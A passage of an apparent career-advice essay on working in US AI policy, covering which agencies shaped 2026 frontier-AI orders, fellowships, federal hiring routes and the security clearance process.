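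Most of the people who reportedly shaped the order would have surprised a reader of the early guides. By Horizon's account, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which has a few dozen staff, led much of the drafting. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles pushed for a voluntary approach, and David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, intervened to delay an earlier version. The NSC's cyber staff weren't central.

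The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, then gave most of the work to agencies. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share the lead on frontier models and consult White House officials. The Treasury has a large role because Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears of attacks on banks. Some deadlines were only 30 days away, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which left no time to hire anyone, so existing staff had the most influence.

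The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability that the agency helps to design. Under a companion memorandum on national security, the NSA's AI Security Center also offers willing companies joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff and advice on protecting data centers. One aim is to prevent distillation, in which a rival copies a model by training another on its answers.

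The obvious civilian candidate for this work was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI already had voluntary testing agreements with the leading developers and had evaluated Chinese models. The June order only requires other agencies to consult NIST, and the memorandum doesn't mention the Commerce Department. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluating. As of June, Horizon considered CAISI's future uncertain and thought the national labs might take over some of its work if it shrank.

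Commerce still had its export controls, which it had previously used mainly on chips and the machines that make them. Within weeks of the order, it used them to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model. Developers have to comply with export controls, although they can decline to share a model with the NSA. The administration has also been willing to take legal action against the states. AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarizes an order from last December that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and restricted some federal funding for states that keep them.

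In dealing with AI companies, the White House has mostly preferred agreements. Vice President JD Vance praised that approach when the accord with six companies came out on September 29 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The companies promised voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These promises resemble the way American law makes public companies oversee their accounts. They suit Jay Clayton, the intelligence director whom Trump chose days later to lead a new AI task force, because he ran the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, according to his ODNI biography.

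The task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, is now the closest thing to a single center of AI policy. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The vice chairs are Emil Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of these four leaders comes from OSTP, the NSC, OMB or Commerce.

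The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, or until about mid-February, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had asked the president's council of science advisers to assess three kinds of risk, including "model control and accountability", the one closest to Brundage's concerns in 2017. The council may not be neutral, since its members in June included Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, later signed the accord.

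Kalil would recognize what has happened to the accord since then. The September text had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that came out of the task force's December 3 meeting with the companies. By December 31 each company is to form a safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and publish a plan for technical controls. By January 31 it should have minimum standards in place and aim to hold a board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so somebody on the task force's staff will have to keep calling to find out when they will. That person could have more effect on the accord than the officials who announced it.

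### What the early lists got right

OSTP was a reasonable recommendation, though Todd's description of it as a top position looks generous now. Its director, Michael Kratsios, has a say in much of the June order, helps lead a plan for the security agencies' computing power and attended the December meeting, but he doesn't run the task force. The NSC has proved a weaker choice, since the June order gives it no role and the memorandum mainly has the national security adviser review other people's work. Matheny's suggestion of OMB, which Todd's list omits, has held up well, because OMB helps lead both the computing plan and the policy on using AI in classified and military systems.

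The omission of the Commerce Department has proved the most serious, and 80,000 Hours' own interview with Kalil contained a hint of the department's importance. Kalil recalled that Congress had once used a fixed speed to define a supercomputer for export purposes, and that Apple complained to the White House that an ordinary computer was about to meet that definition. More than three years before the chip controls of 2022, anyone who expected computing power to matter for AI could have asked which office administered such rules.

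Overlooking the Treasury was more forgivable. Horizon doubts that many people would have predicted its role even six months before the June order. Specializing in testing, already a good choice at the Pentagon, gives some protection against such surprises. CAISI, the NSA and the national labs all have a use for testing, so a tester whose agency loses the work has a fair chance of moving to the agency that takes it over.

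## Getting in: degrees, fellowships and direct hiring

The advisers told most people to finish graduate school before joining an agency. Baker's speakers recommended collecting credentials first, because someone who enters the executive branch with only a bachelor's degree starts at too junior a level. 80,000 Hours agreed in its 2023 revision, saying it's very difficult to work up from an entry-level job.

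Most agencies rank jobs on the General Schedule, which runs from GS-1 to GS-15. A bachelor's degree normally qualifies someone for GS-5, a master's or law degree for GS-9, and a PhD for GS-11, according to *US Policy Master's Degrees*, a guide by people with several years of policy work in Washington. Relevant experience can substitute for a degree.

On the pay scale alone, the advice isn't obviously right. Federal rules let an employee in a typical professional job move from GS-5 to GS-7, GS-9, GS-11, GS-12 and GS-13, after at least a year at each grade. At that pace, someone who starts at GS-5 straight from college reaches GS-9 after two years, just as a classmate with a new two-year master's enters at the same grade. A PhD looks worse, because someone who finishes one after five and a half years enters at GS-11, when both classmates could already be at GS-13. Baker also noted that PhDs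 start higher, but perhaps no higher than they would have reached by then without the degree.

Few people rise that fast, though. Many jobs have a promotion ladder that stops well below GS-13, and moving to a job with a higher one means competing again, often with people who have graduate degrees. *US Policy Master's Degrees* reports that the share of employees with a master's rises from 13 percent at GS-9 to 32 percent at GS-15, and the share with a PhD from 0.5 to 14 percent. Still, about 42 percent of those at GS-15 have only an undergraduate degree, and many employees earn a master's after they join, often at their agency's expense. So the figures are better evidence for getting a graduate degree at some point than for getting one before joining.

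### Which degree for which office

Baker looked up the degrees of people in jobs readers might want. About half of the NSC's staff had law degrees and about half had policy master's degrees. Nearly all of the last five directors of OSTP, DARPA and IARPA had PhDs in science or engineering, as did most program managers at DARPA and IARPA. Law degrees were common among recent secretaries of state, commerce and homeland security and directors of national intelligence, while recent defense secretaries had a mix of other degrees. Baker counted only five people for each top post, so one or two appointments could change the pattern.

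| Degree | Usual time | Usual starting grade | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy master's | Two years, sometimes less | GS-9 | NSC, defense and foreign policy offices, think tanks |
| Law degree | Three years, full-time | GS-9 | NSC, agency legal offices, Congress |
| Machine learning master's | Two years, with a heavy course load | GS-9 | Technical work, such as testing models |
| PhD | Five to six years in the US, about three in Britain | GS-11 | DARPA, IARPA, OSTP, senior research-funding posts |

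The advisers disagreed about how elite a law school has to be. 80,000 Hours recommended Yale, Harvard or possibly another top-six school. Baker thought the most useful policy jobs didn't require a school like Harvard, and suggested national-security law programs at Georgetown, George Washington and George Mason as well as the usual top 14 schools. A commenter objected that the top national-security jobs that go to lawyers usually go to graduates of a few elite schools. Both views could be right if an elite degree matters a lot for the few top appointments and much less for the many jobs below them. Baker's evidence on this was limited, since it came mostly from one lawyer, and a reviewer thought several points were wrong.

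They also differed on where to take a policy master's. 80,000 Hours advised going to one of the top six policy schools. Baker and *US Policy Master's Degrees* put more weight on being in Washington, where students can work in a congressional office or think tank by day and take classes in the evening. Many of the teachers there also have policy jobs. Studying in Washington seems better for most people, because the job and the contacts may be worth more than the classes. Someone admitted to Princeton's policy school has a good reason to go there instead, since it pays every student's tuition. The other leading programs charge $62,000 to $132,000 for two years, before financial aid.

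80,000 Hours recommended a machine learning master's from a top-ten computer science department, but *US Policy Master's Degrees* generally advises against a technical degree for people who only want to get into policy. Baker's speakers warned that even world experts rarely use their expertise in government, except in laboratories or on a few subjects such as cryptography. Their warning was probably fair in 2021, but a machine learning graduate has a better chance of using the degree now that the NSA and CAISI test frontier models.

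The guide also recommends working for one to three years before graduate school, except for people changing careers. The average student in a policy master's program is about 26 and has roughly three years' experience. Baker suggested spending that time in Congress or at a think tank, and waiting until after the degree to join the executive branch. A year or two of such work also lets people find out whether they like policy before paying for graduate school.

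### The fellowships

Graduates still needed a first policy job, and regular openings were hard to get. Baker reported that junior think tank jobs commonly drew hundreds of applicants. The advisers therefore recommended fellowships, which place people in government offices for a limited time. At least five were available by the end of 2021.

| Fellowship | For whom | Length | Who pays | Leads directly to a permanent post? | Late 2026 |
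|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential Management Fellows | Recent graduates with any advanced degree | Two years | The agency | Often | Closed |
| AAAS Science and Technology Policy Fellowships | Scientists with PhDs, engineers with master's degrees | One year, often two | AAAS and other sponsors | No | Running |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | Experienced technologists | One year | The government | No | Running |
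| TechCongress | Mid-career technologists, with a junior track for recent graduates | About a year | TechCongress, a nonprofit | No | Running |
| Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship | Early- and mid-career people worried about AI or biological risks | Varied by placement | Open Philanthropy, a foundation | No | Continued by Horizon |

The Presidential Management Fellows program was the one most clearly designed to produce career civil servants. President Carter started it in 1977. Fellows worked at an agency for two years, with at least 80 hours of formal training a year and four to six months in a different job. Those who finished could convert to a permanent post. OPM's *Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program* (2025) says agencies paid $8,000 per fellow hired, or $2 million to $2.5 million a year in total, which implies roughly 250 to 310 hires a year.

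President Trump ordered the program's end on February 19, 2025, in the White House's *Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (2025). Within weeks, agencies had fired hundreds of fellows or put them on leave, according to Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed after Trump killed the federal fellows* (2025). OPM canceled the announcement of that year's finalists and gave the remaining fellows, fewer than 650, until July 2026 at the latest to convert or leave. It argued that agencies had other ways to hire people with advanced degrees and expected to save about $1.8 million a year in central costs. That is only about $6,400 per fellow, a weak reason to close a program whose members OPM itself called "top talent."

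The closure of the Presidential Management Fellows program was especially bad for people who had followed the advice closely. 80,000 Hours listed the program first among its fellowships in July 2023. A reader who started a two-year master's that fall would have graduated in spring 2025, just after OPM dropped the finalists.

The fellowships run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) have survived. AAAS's sponsors include the Moore Foundation and scientific societies. Of the 148 fellows in the 2025–26 class, 102 went to the executive branch and 38 to Congress, according to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). The 2026–27 assignments listed in AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* still include the defense department, NIST, the Department of Energy and the NSF. Fellows spend one or two years inside an agency, then have to find a job there or leave.

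Presidential Innovation Fellows are usually further along in their careers. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* (2026) reports that 17 technologists, some from leading companies, would spend a year at ten agencies, including NIST, CISA, the Department of Energy and the Executive Office of the President. Those four are very good placements for someone who wants to work on AI, but 17 places are too few to plan a career around.

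TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, so it doesn't lead directly into the executive branch. The 15 people it placed in its sixteenth group work on subjects including AI and export controls, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. The advisers still recommended TechCongress because administrations often recruit political appointees from their own party's congressional staff.

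Open Philanthropy's fellowship suited the advisers' readers best. BlueDot Impact describes it as helping people who wanted to reduce long-term risks from AI or biology find full-time policy jobs and mentors. Horizon later took over the program. 80,000 Hours was recommending Horizon's fellowship by 2023, in an article that also disclosed that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest funder. Critics have objected to private donors paying for people to work in government, but the program gave applicants without contacts in Washington help they needed.

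In June 2026 Horizon added an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which aims to place experienced technical and policy people in federal offices as soon as possible. That speed could matter a lot to applicants. AAAS opened applications for its 2026–27 fellowships on September 1, 2025, according to Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025), so its fellows had to apply many months before they could start. Horizon also runs a fellowship for the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's program to use AI in science.

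### Applying without a fellowship

The government advertises most civil service jobs on the website USAJOBS, but Baker's speakers said that blindly applying there wouldn't get people far. Typically, personnel staff screen the applications and send the hiring manager a list of qualified candidates, called a certificate. Applicants who could do the job may still be left off the list if they don't describe their experience in the terms of the announcement. Baker therefore told applicants to have someone who knew what reviewers wanted go over their application, and to call in favors to get that help. *US Policy Master's Degrees* adds that employers never advertise many policy jobs and instead fill them through people they trust.

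Hiring was also slow. In the late 2010s, agencies took a little over three months on average to fill a job, against an official target of 80 days, and a security clearance could make the wait much longer. An agency could easily lose an engineer to a company before holding an interview.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence tried to fix this in 2020. Its first set of proposals that year covered the hiring process, links between universities and government, and staff exchanges with companies. Its second set included two new institutions. A National Reserve Digital Corps would let technologists work for the government part-time, and a Digital Service Academy would train civilians for government much as the military academies train officers. The reserve was more practical for anyone in a hurry, since an academy would need years to produce its first graduates. According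 to Horizon, the White House adopted a similar idea in a June 2026 national security memorandum, directing OPM to create an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve," a pool of vetted outside experts whom agencies can call on.

80,000 Hours advised against two direct routes, one of which was joining the military to reach AI policy later. Recruits compete with many others for promotion through many ranks, and at first they do only work unrelated to AI. 80,000 Hours made a partial exception for people who already had military experience, particularly graduates of an elite academy such as West Point and officers at the rank of captain or above (lieutenant or above in the Navy). Their experience could help them get national-security jobs.

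Another route was an entry-level job at an agency. 80,000 Hours thought a congressional staffer would learn more and make better contacts than a graduate who went straight into a federal department. That is probably right for someone who wants to influence laws or win a political appointment. It is less convincing for someone who wants to test models at NIST, where they would learn the work itself in a junior technical job.

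### How hiring works now

OPM is trying to speed up hiring with shared certificates, which let several agencies hire from a single competition. Its director, Scott Kupor, complained that an applicant rejected by one agency may be well qualified for a job at another and never hear about it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* (2026). The Biden administration had also used shared certificates.

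In June, Kupor (2026) told agencies in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* that 3,529 people in ten pools had already qualified and were available. The pools covered fields such as software, cybersecurity, contracting, personnel and project management, but none was for policy analysts.

The best-paid pools belong to Tech Force, which the administration launched in December 2025 to bring in early-career software and data engineers for two years. It mostly hires at GS-13 or GS-14, for about $130,000 to $195,000 a year, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). The three Tech Force pools in Kupor's memo are all at GS-14, three grades above the normal starting point for a PhD. Candidates take an outside technical test, submit a resume and have at least one interview. This undercuts the advisers' central rule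 for young engineers who can pass, because they can now start at a high grade without spending five years on a doctorate.

But passing doesn't guarantee a job. The three pools held 911 people in June. By August, OPM had hired about 300 people through Tech Force, against an original goal of 1,000, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing* (2026). Even if all 300 came from those pools, more than 600 people who had passed still had no Tech Force job. Kupor said that selections are held up by, among other things, finding people for interview panels, confirming funding and starting the security check. In October, OPM held a virtual "hire-palooza" only for people already in the hiring process, according to Newhouse's *OPM touts ‘hire-palooza’ event for early-career employees* (2026).

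A friendly manager also has less power to hire than in 2019. Every new or refilled vacancy now needs approval from an agency committee that includes the deputy head and chief of staff, the trade news site ExecutiveGov reported. OPM's *Guidance on Executive Order 14356, Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring* tells the committees to use their own judgment and not "routinely defer to the recommendations of others." For fiscal 2026, agencies could hire only one person for every four who left until they had an approved staffing plan. National-security jobs were exempt from that ratio and none of the rules applied to the White House, so the rules restricted hiring more at civilian science agencies than at most of the offices on the advisers' early lists.

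Applicants have other reasons to hesitate. Nextgov/FCW reports that more than 19,500 technology employees left or lost their federal jobs in 2025. That year agencies also withdrew offers from many students in Scholarship for Service, a program that pays for college in return for a promise to work in government cybersecurity. OPM now wants at least a third of outside hires to be early in their careers. But the Partnership for Public Service argued that easier entry won't be enough if the jobs are less stable, according to Government Executive (2026). *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest* (Newhouse, 2026) describes Kupor and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, urging students at Texas Christian University in November to consider federal careers.

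### Two applicants, in 2019 and 2026

Suppose a physicist who can program finishes a PhD in 2019 and wants to work on AI in government. An AAAS fellowship is the obvious first choice, because it could place them in the Defense Department or the NSF for up to two years. They could also apply to be a Presidential Management Fellow, which offers a better chance of a permanent job, or work at IARPA as a SETA contractor. Applying directly for a federal job would probably start them at GS-11, most likely at an agency with a use for physics.

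If the physicist graduates in December 2026 instead, they have lost the Presidential Management Fellows program but gained at least as much. They may have missed this year's AAAS round, so it makes sense to take the Tech Force test now and apply to AAAS next fall. Horizon's Genesis Mission fellowship is also worth considering. Tech Force would pay much better than a GS-11 job, but the physicist should find out what the work is before accepting, because an agency that needs a software engineer may have no AI safety work for them.

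In 2019, the Presidential Management Fellows program suits a policy graduate with a new master's from Georgetown and no technical background very well. If they get in and an agency hires them, they get two years of training and a good chance of staying on. If not, they can apply for GS-9 jobs, ideally at an office where they interned during the degree, or look for work in Congress.

In 2026 this person's position is clearly worse. AAAS wants scientists and engineers, and Tech Force is for people who can pass a technical interview. Of the ten shared pools, the nearest match is for project analysts at GS-9, where 434 people had already qualified by June. OPM has announced a fellowship in project management and data science, but a project manager may never work on policy. Horizon's fellowships come closest to what the graduate wants, though its Rapid Response program calls for experience that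 a new graduate may lack. They should apply to Horizon anyway and look for a congressional job at the same time. Congress does its own hiring, so the graduate wouldn't need approval from an agency's committee, and a few years there could help them enter the executive branch later at a higher level.

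## Getting and keeping a security clearance

A job offer from the NSA or the Pentagon's policy staff usually depends on a security clearance, which can take longer to get than the offer. The career advisers mostly recommended precautions: staying off drugs, being careful around foreign contacts, keeping good records and not posting anything regrettable online. They said much less about the wait, which even honest applicants with clean records face.

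### Levels and sponsors

Classified information has three levels, based on how much its release could harm national security. Releasing confidential information could cause damage, secret information serious damage, and top secret information "exceptionally grave damage." Some intelligence is also sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which officials keep in separate compartments with their own access lists. SCI isn't a fourth level, but a person with a top secret clearance needs further approval to see it, and even then sees only what their work requires.

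Jobs at the NSC and in the intelligence community normally require a top secret clearance with SCI access. Many jobs at the NSF and NIST require no clearance, so someone with a complicated history can still work on AI in government.

A federal agency or a company with classified work has to sponsor anyone applying for a security clearance, so students can't get one in advance to impress employers. A first clearance usually comes with an internship, military service or a contractor job, such as a SETA post at IARPA. The government pays for it. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) puts the cost of a first top secret clearance at more than $5,000 in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, its 2025 study of how to bring AI experts into government quickly. Non-citizens aren't eligible, although agencies can sometimes give them limited access.

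### From the offer to the decision

After a conditional offer, the applicant fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, arrests, drugs and mental health. Most of the questions cover the past seven or ten years. 80,000 Hours advised readers to keep a record of every foreign trip and address from the past ten years, and of someone who can confirm each address. This is probably the most useful advice on the subject, because the record is easy to keep but very hard to reconstruct later.

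Incomplete paperwork causes delays. Investigators returned 2.9 percent of questionnaires in the spring of 2026, and a rejected case takes an average of 12.5 days to fix, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform. A new form with simpler questions should replace the SF-86 by September 2027, but agencies collected only a little over 300 copies of the new form in the spring quarter of 2026.

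Officials may then let the applicant start work based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick record checks. In the spring of 2026, this preliminary approval took an average of 24 days for the tier of jobs that includes top secret work and 11 days for the tier that includes secret work. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of workers don't have to wait for a final decision. But only about half of agencies supplied data, and the estimate includes people in low-risk jobs that don't involve classified information.

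Applicants who start work before their full clearance is granted still need an interim clearance to see classified material. Experts told LawAI that some agencies restrict interim clearances so heavily that the holder can do little with one.

Investigators check records and interview the applicant, family, friends, employers and neighbors. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95 percent of the government's background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office.

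The CIA, the NSA and several other intelligence agencies also use a polygraph, which records breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning. In 2003 the National Research Council concluded that polygraphs weren't accurate enough for screening employees. In its example, an agency tests 10,000 people, ten of whom are spies. If the test is set to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people also fail.

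An adjudicator then reads the file and decides. DCSA makes 85 percent of the government's clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). An applicant who faces a denial receives written reasons, can reply with evidence and can appeal. A contractor's employee can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges have since rarely examined the merits of a denial. An agency can also withdraw the job offer for some other reason while the case is open, which leaves the applicant with no denial to appeal.

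Vetting continues after approval. Employees used to face a new investigation about every five years, but DCSA stopped offering these at the end of June 2026. Automated checks of criminal, financial and other records now run continuously, and employees have to report foreign travel and any close new foreign contacts themselves.

It's hard to say how many applicants fail. The council's quarterly report gives no denial rate. ODNI's annual reports to Congress in the 2010s listed denial rates for individual intelligence agencies, mostly in single digits. A low rate is only partly reassuring, because it leaves out people who withdrew, whose employers gave up on them, or who never applied because they expected to fail.

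### How officials weigh a problem

Adjudicators follow 13 guidelines from an ODNI directive that took effect in June 2017. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computer systems. Each guideline describes facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it.

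The adjudicator considers the whole person rather than using a points system. The factors include how serious the conduct was, how often it happened, how long ago, how old the applicant was, whether it is likely to happen again and whether someone could use it for blackmail. A large debt from a medical emergency that the applicant is steadily paying off counts against them much less than the same debt run up by gambling last winter. If doubt remains, the adjudicator has to decide against the applicant.

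Most problems matter less as time passes, but dishonesty on the form creates a new one. Someone who used drugs at 22 and hides it at 28 adds a lie from the day they signed the form to a six-year-old problem, and they may have committed a federal crime. An applicant who realizes they left something out should correct it before an investigator raises it, since the guidelines give credit for that.

One of Baker's speakers in 2021 suggested reading the SF-86 well before applying. That is good advice as long as applicants use the form to gather records and change habits, not to decide what to omit.

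### Drugs, second passports, foreign friends and online writing

The advisers' rules on drugs differ only about marijuana use between one and five years ago. Baker's speaker advised against having used marijuana in the last year, or harder drugs in at least the last five. 80,000 Hours, in its 2023 revision, warned that any recreational drug use in the past five years could make a clearance harder to get. Even on marijuana the two may be compatible, since the speaker was giving a minimum and 80,000 Hours was describing a difficulty.

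The official guidelines set no fixed period of abstinence from drugs in 2021, and LawAI found none in 2025. By law, agencies can't clear anyone who currently uses drugs illegally or is addicted to them. For past use, LawAI reports that officials often treat anything within 365 days of the application as disqualifying. Its experts said that some agencies tolerate almost no past use, while others discount use from several years ago. In December 2021, ODNI told agencies that past recreational marijuana use was relevant but shouldn't decide a case by itself, and that applicants should stop by the time they sign the clearance form. Marijuana use that is legal under state law still counts because it breaks federal law.

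The speaker's one-year rule for marijuana therefore fits official practice better, but 80,000 Hours' five-year rule is safer for applicants to strict agencies. Someone who last smoked marijuana six years ago satisfies both rules but still has to report it, because the SF-86 covers drug use over the past seven years.

Dual citizenship matters less than the advice suggests. Under the 2017 guidelines, holding a second passport doesn't disqualify applicants unless it creates a real conflict with American interests or they try to hide it. Earlier guidelines were stricter, and some applicants had to give up a foreign passport. Having voted in a foreign election ten years ago matters little for most applicants, but working for a foreign government or entering the United States on the foreign passport is more serious.

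80,000 Hours also warned about having many close friends who are foreign citizens, particularly citizens of countries hostile to the United States. Under the guidelines, the number of friends matters less than whether a foreign government could exploit one of them. Calling a friend in Ottawa every week is unlikely to matter much, but calling one who works at a Chinese military university that often could lead to a denial, especially if the friend depends on the applicant for money. Applicants have to list foreigners with whom they have close and continuing contact, which for a researcher can include co-authors.

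Baker's speakers recommended keeping a low profile online. Investigators may look at public social media posts, but under a 2016 ODNI directive they can't demand passwords. The guidelines don't penalize ordinary political opinions or the belief that AI might kill everyone. A post hurts an application if it supports violence against the government, reveals protected information or shows drug use that the applicant left off the form.

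The advice to stay quiet is therefore more about reputation and political vetting than about clearances. It also conflicts with the same series' tip that technical people should publish something to show an interest in policy. A few careful articles about AI should help someone get a first job more than they endanger a clearance.

### How long it takes

The backlog of investigations peaked at about 725,000 in April 2018. Reducing it was the first phase of a reform that began that year, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025), and by 2020 the backlog had fallen to about 200,000. Waits also became shorter. ExecutiveGov reported average waits for 2019 and 2020 from a committee that advises the government on contractors' access to classified information. ClearanceJobs, a job site for people with clearances, published the figures for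 late 2025 in *How long does it take to get a clearance Q1 2026 update* (2026).

| Period | Whose cases | Secret | Top secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Contractors, most cases | 163 days | 305 days |
| Third quarter of 2020 | Contractors, most cases | 89 days | 135 days |
| October–December 2025 | Contractors, fastest 90 percent | 156 days | 227 days |
| January–March 2026 | All groups, fastest 90 percent | 85 days | 148 days |
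| April–June 2026 | Contractors, all cases | 197 days | 243 days |

The improvement in 2020 may have been smaller than it looks. GAO found that 86 percent of the timeliness figures it analyzed were inaccurate, and that much of the data published from 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. Figures for different groups also aren't comparable. As ClearanceJobs points out, the council's averages include a very large number of military recruits, who are presumably young and have less history to check. A PhD applying for a civilian job probably shouldn't expect the average wait.

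In 2026, contractors seeking a top secret clearance wait longer for the adjudicator's decision than for the investigation. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) announced that investigations had become the fastest in more than a decade. But the whole process still takes 243 days, according to ClearanceJobs: 20 to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the adjudicator's decision.

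A DCSA official described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). If AI mostly speeds up the record checks, the file will reach the adjudicator sooner, but the adjudication itself will take just as long.

Averages also hide the slow cases. In the spring of 2026, top secret and similar investigations averaged 67 days for the fastest 90 percent of cases and 82 days for all of them. If both averages cover the same cases, the slowest tenth averaged:

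*(82 − 0.9 × 67) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 217 days*

For some applicants, the investigation alone takes more than three times as long as it does for everyone else. People who have lived abroad or have many foreign contacts should expect a higher than normal chance of being in this group.

The clearance backlog may soon lengthen the wait again. The Performance Accountability Council reports that it fell from 259,000 cases in mid-2024 to 101,000 in early 2026, then rose to 121,000 in the spring. A supplement to the council's report gives a figure above 152,000, and neither document explains the difference. At CISA, roughly 250 prospective hires were waiting for clearances in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

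A wait of 243 days can easily cause a job offer to fall through. Someone who turned down a $150,000 job and waited without pay would lose about $100,000. Most people can't afford that, so they take another job and may decide to keep it. The manager who wanted to hire them may leave, or the agency may lose the funding for the post. A one-year fellow whose clearance took as long as a contractor's would have about four months left for classified work. The wait could also take up a third of the two-year government stints that Matheny recommended.

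### What a clearance is worth

The most obvious benefit of a clearance is access to the work. An expert without one can publish ideas about how to test AI models for hacking ability, but can't see whether the NSA's classified test is any good or attend the meeting where officials discuss the results.

A clearance also makes the holder cheaper and quicker to hire. An employer who needs someone for classified work next month will probably prefer an adequate candidate with a clearance to a slightly better candidate without one. Other officials may speak more freely with a colleague who has passed the same checks.

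Employees who already have a clearance should be able to change jobs quickly, and the official average within the Defense Department is about two days. LawAI found that moving between agencies can take weeks or months, even when the new job needs no higher clearance than the old one. An unresolved alert from continuous vetting can also stop a move, and ClearanceJobs reported that contractors had complained to DCSA about having no reliable timetable for resolving these alerts. An employee may therefore be unable to start classified work in a new office while still doing it in the old one.

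People lose access to classified information when they leave a job that requires it, but they may get it back without repeating the whole process. LawAI reports that contractors need a new clearance if they haven't used the old one for more than 24 months. According to GAO, the government's newer rules require full initial vetting only for people who have been away for more than five years. A political appointee who leaves when their party loses the White House and returns four years later has passed the 24-month limit but not the five-year one.

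### What it costs

Clearance holders can't discuss classified work with their families, old colleagues or most AI researchers, and this duty lasts for life. An effective altruist who spends five years on a classified program may therefore have no way to show a future employer or donor what they achieved. 80,000 Hours recommended practicing discretion early by keeping track of where each piece of confidential information came from and who may hear it. This habit is also useful in Washington for people who never handle classified information.

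People with SCI access also agree to submit relevant writing for government review before they publish it, including after they leave. The Supreme Court upheld such an agreement in 1980, when it let the government take the profits from a book that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published without review. Reviews can take weeks or months, so a former official who wants to comment on a new AI model could easily miss the debate.

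In late 1968 Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned Henry Kissinger, the incoming national security adviser, about a less obvious drawback of access to information above top secret. Ellsberg said Kissinger would first feel exhilarated, then foolish for having written about these subjects without that information. After a couple of weeks, he would start to think everyone else was the fool. When an expert without access spoke, Kissinger would wonder what that person would say if they knew what he knew, and would stop listening. Ellsberg recounted the conversation in his 2002 memoir, *Secrets*.

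This is one man's account of his own warning, but it's plausible that having a clearance could lead officials to stop learning from people without one. That seems more dangerous for AI than for, say, missile counts. A spy satellite may give officials the best available figure for a rival's missiles, but most of what anyone knows about advanced AI comes from people at companies and universities, many of whom have no clearance. An official who stopped learning from them would soon be out of date. The best precaution is probably to keep reading public research and talking to outsiders about public matters.

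### When presidents revoke clearances

The advisers said that people lose clearances because of their own conduct. Since 2025, people have also lost them over political disputes. On the first day of his second term, President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of dozens of former intelligence officials who had signed a 2020 letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. In March 2025 he ordered the same for Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and others. In April he revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election, and suspended the clearances of people at Krebs's employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne.

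Many of these people had left government and no longer needed access, so losing their clearances was partly symbolic. But losing a clearance can end the career of someone still working in national security. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, including Vinh Nguyen, a senior NSA data scientist who worked on AI.

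Courts have offered some protection, though they are usually reluctant to intervene in clearance decisions. In 2025 federal judges struck down orders that included clearance suspensions against four law firms, and that December another judge blocked the revocation of the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. But a lawsuit takes months, and an analyst without a clearance can't do classified work in the meantime.

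The risk to a junior AI specialist is still small. It's greater for someone who has worked for prominent politicians or signed partisan letters, and Krebs's case shows that it can extend to colleagues who did neither. This risk, which the advisers didn't give as a reason for keeping a low profile, makes that advice stronger than it was in 2021.

### Clearing AI experts before a crisis

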